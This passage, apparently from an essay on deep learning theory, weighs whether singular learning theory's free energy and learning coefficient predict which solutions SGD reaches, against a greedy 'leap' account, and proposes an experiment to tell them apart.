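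A search in stages would favour the pair. If every parameter had two possible settings, searching for the pair's mechanisms separately would take at most 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 trials, while searching for the single mechanism could take 2^15 = 32,768. Gradient descent benefits from partial progress in the same way, although it doesn't work by trial and error.

The greedy view explains why staircases are easy and why SGD learns z5 before the larger product, but "greedy" needs a precise definition. A rule that always took the largest available reduction in loss would choose the product, which lowers the squared error by 9, over z5, which lowers it by 1. The rule has to favour what the gradient can detect soonest, and for sparse functions the leap measures this.

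A rule based only on improvements in the loss would also misdescribe parity, where the relevant weights grow while the loss is almost flat. How easy a function is to learn also depends on the initial weights, the loss function and whether training reuses examples. The greedy rule therefore describes a particular training procedure, and changing the procedure can change the rule's predictions.

It also leaves open which weights a network ends up with after reaching zero loss, a question that free energy might answer. Many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well at that point, so reducing the loss can no longer guide the search. Random noise can still move the network among these settings, and the volume of good weights then matters.

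### Free energy within reach

This suggests a compromise, which is to use free energy to compare only the solutions that training can reach from its current position. Murfet similarly thought it hard to relate the posterior to training when two solutions lie far apart, because the outcome depends on the whole path. He was more hopeful about nearby alternatives, such as a choice between a simple next step and a more complex one that lowers the loss further.

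His group was also studying posteriors over only part of a network's weights. They freeze all the weights outside that part, which might be a single attention head, and estimate λ for it alone. This could detect a change in the head that an estimate for the whole network would miss, but the researcher still has to choose which weights to leave free.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* gives a mathematical version for training that starts at zero loss. In its candidate limit, training ends in the most degenerate set it can reach by a continuous path through zero-loss weights. Suppose those weights form two separate pieces with coefficients ½ and ¼. A run that starts in the first piece stays there, even though the leading-order formula gives odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the second with 10,000 examples.

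Restricting the free-energy account to regions that training can reach may reconcile it with these cases but leave it uninformative. In the reversed example, the leap already determines that z5 is within reach after thousands of steps and the product only after millions, so free energy adds nothing to the prediction of which is learned first. And if researchers call a region reachable only after they have seen training reach it, no result can count against the account.

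The toy autoencoder also shows that a strong version of the free-energy account fails even if it considers only reachable solutions, since SGD moved from the plain pentagon to the one with a constant output even though the latter had higher free energy. A defender could argue that SGD's noise was weak, so that it behaved like a posterior with more than 1,590 examples, where the pentagon with a constant output is preferred. That is possible, but unless the noise is measured independently, this argument adds another adjustable quantity.

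Even the weaker version rules out a transition that lowers both the loss and λ when the bounded terms also favour the new region. Researchers can look for such transitions without knowing the height of any barrier. The language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained is worth checking, because its estimated λ fell during some stages. More accurate estimates of λ, together with the loss and the bounded terms, could show whether those stages violate the hypothesis.

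The estimated coefficient could remain useful even if the cases do count against the free-energy account. Murfet pointed out that the coefficient measures how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, whether or not SGD samples the posterior. If the coefficient keeps tracking the structures that form inside networks, he expects the formal link to matter less to people who use it.

An experiment could test whether free energy predicts anything beyond reachability by giving a network two possible next steps with the same leap and equally strong initial gradients, but different values of λ. If the steps lower the loss by the same amount and the bounded terms are comparable, the restricted account predicts that training will usually take the step with the lower λ. If training took each step equally often, or took the one with the higher λ more often, free energy would add nothing to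 what the leap and the gradient already explain about the choice.
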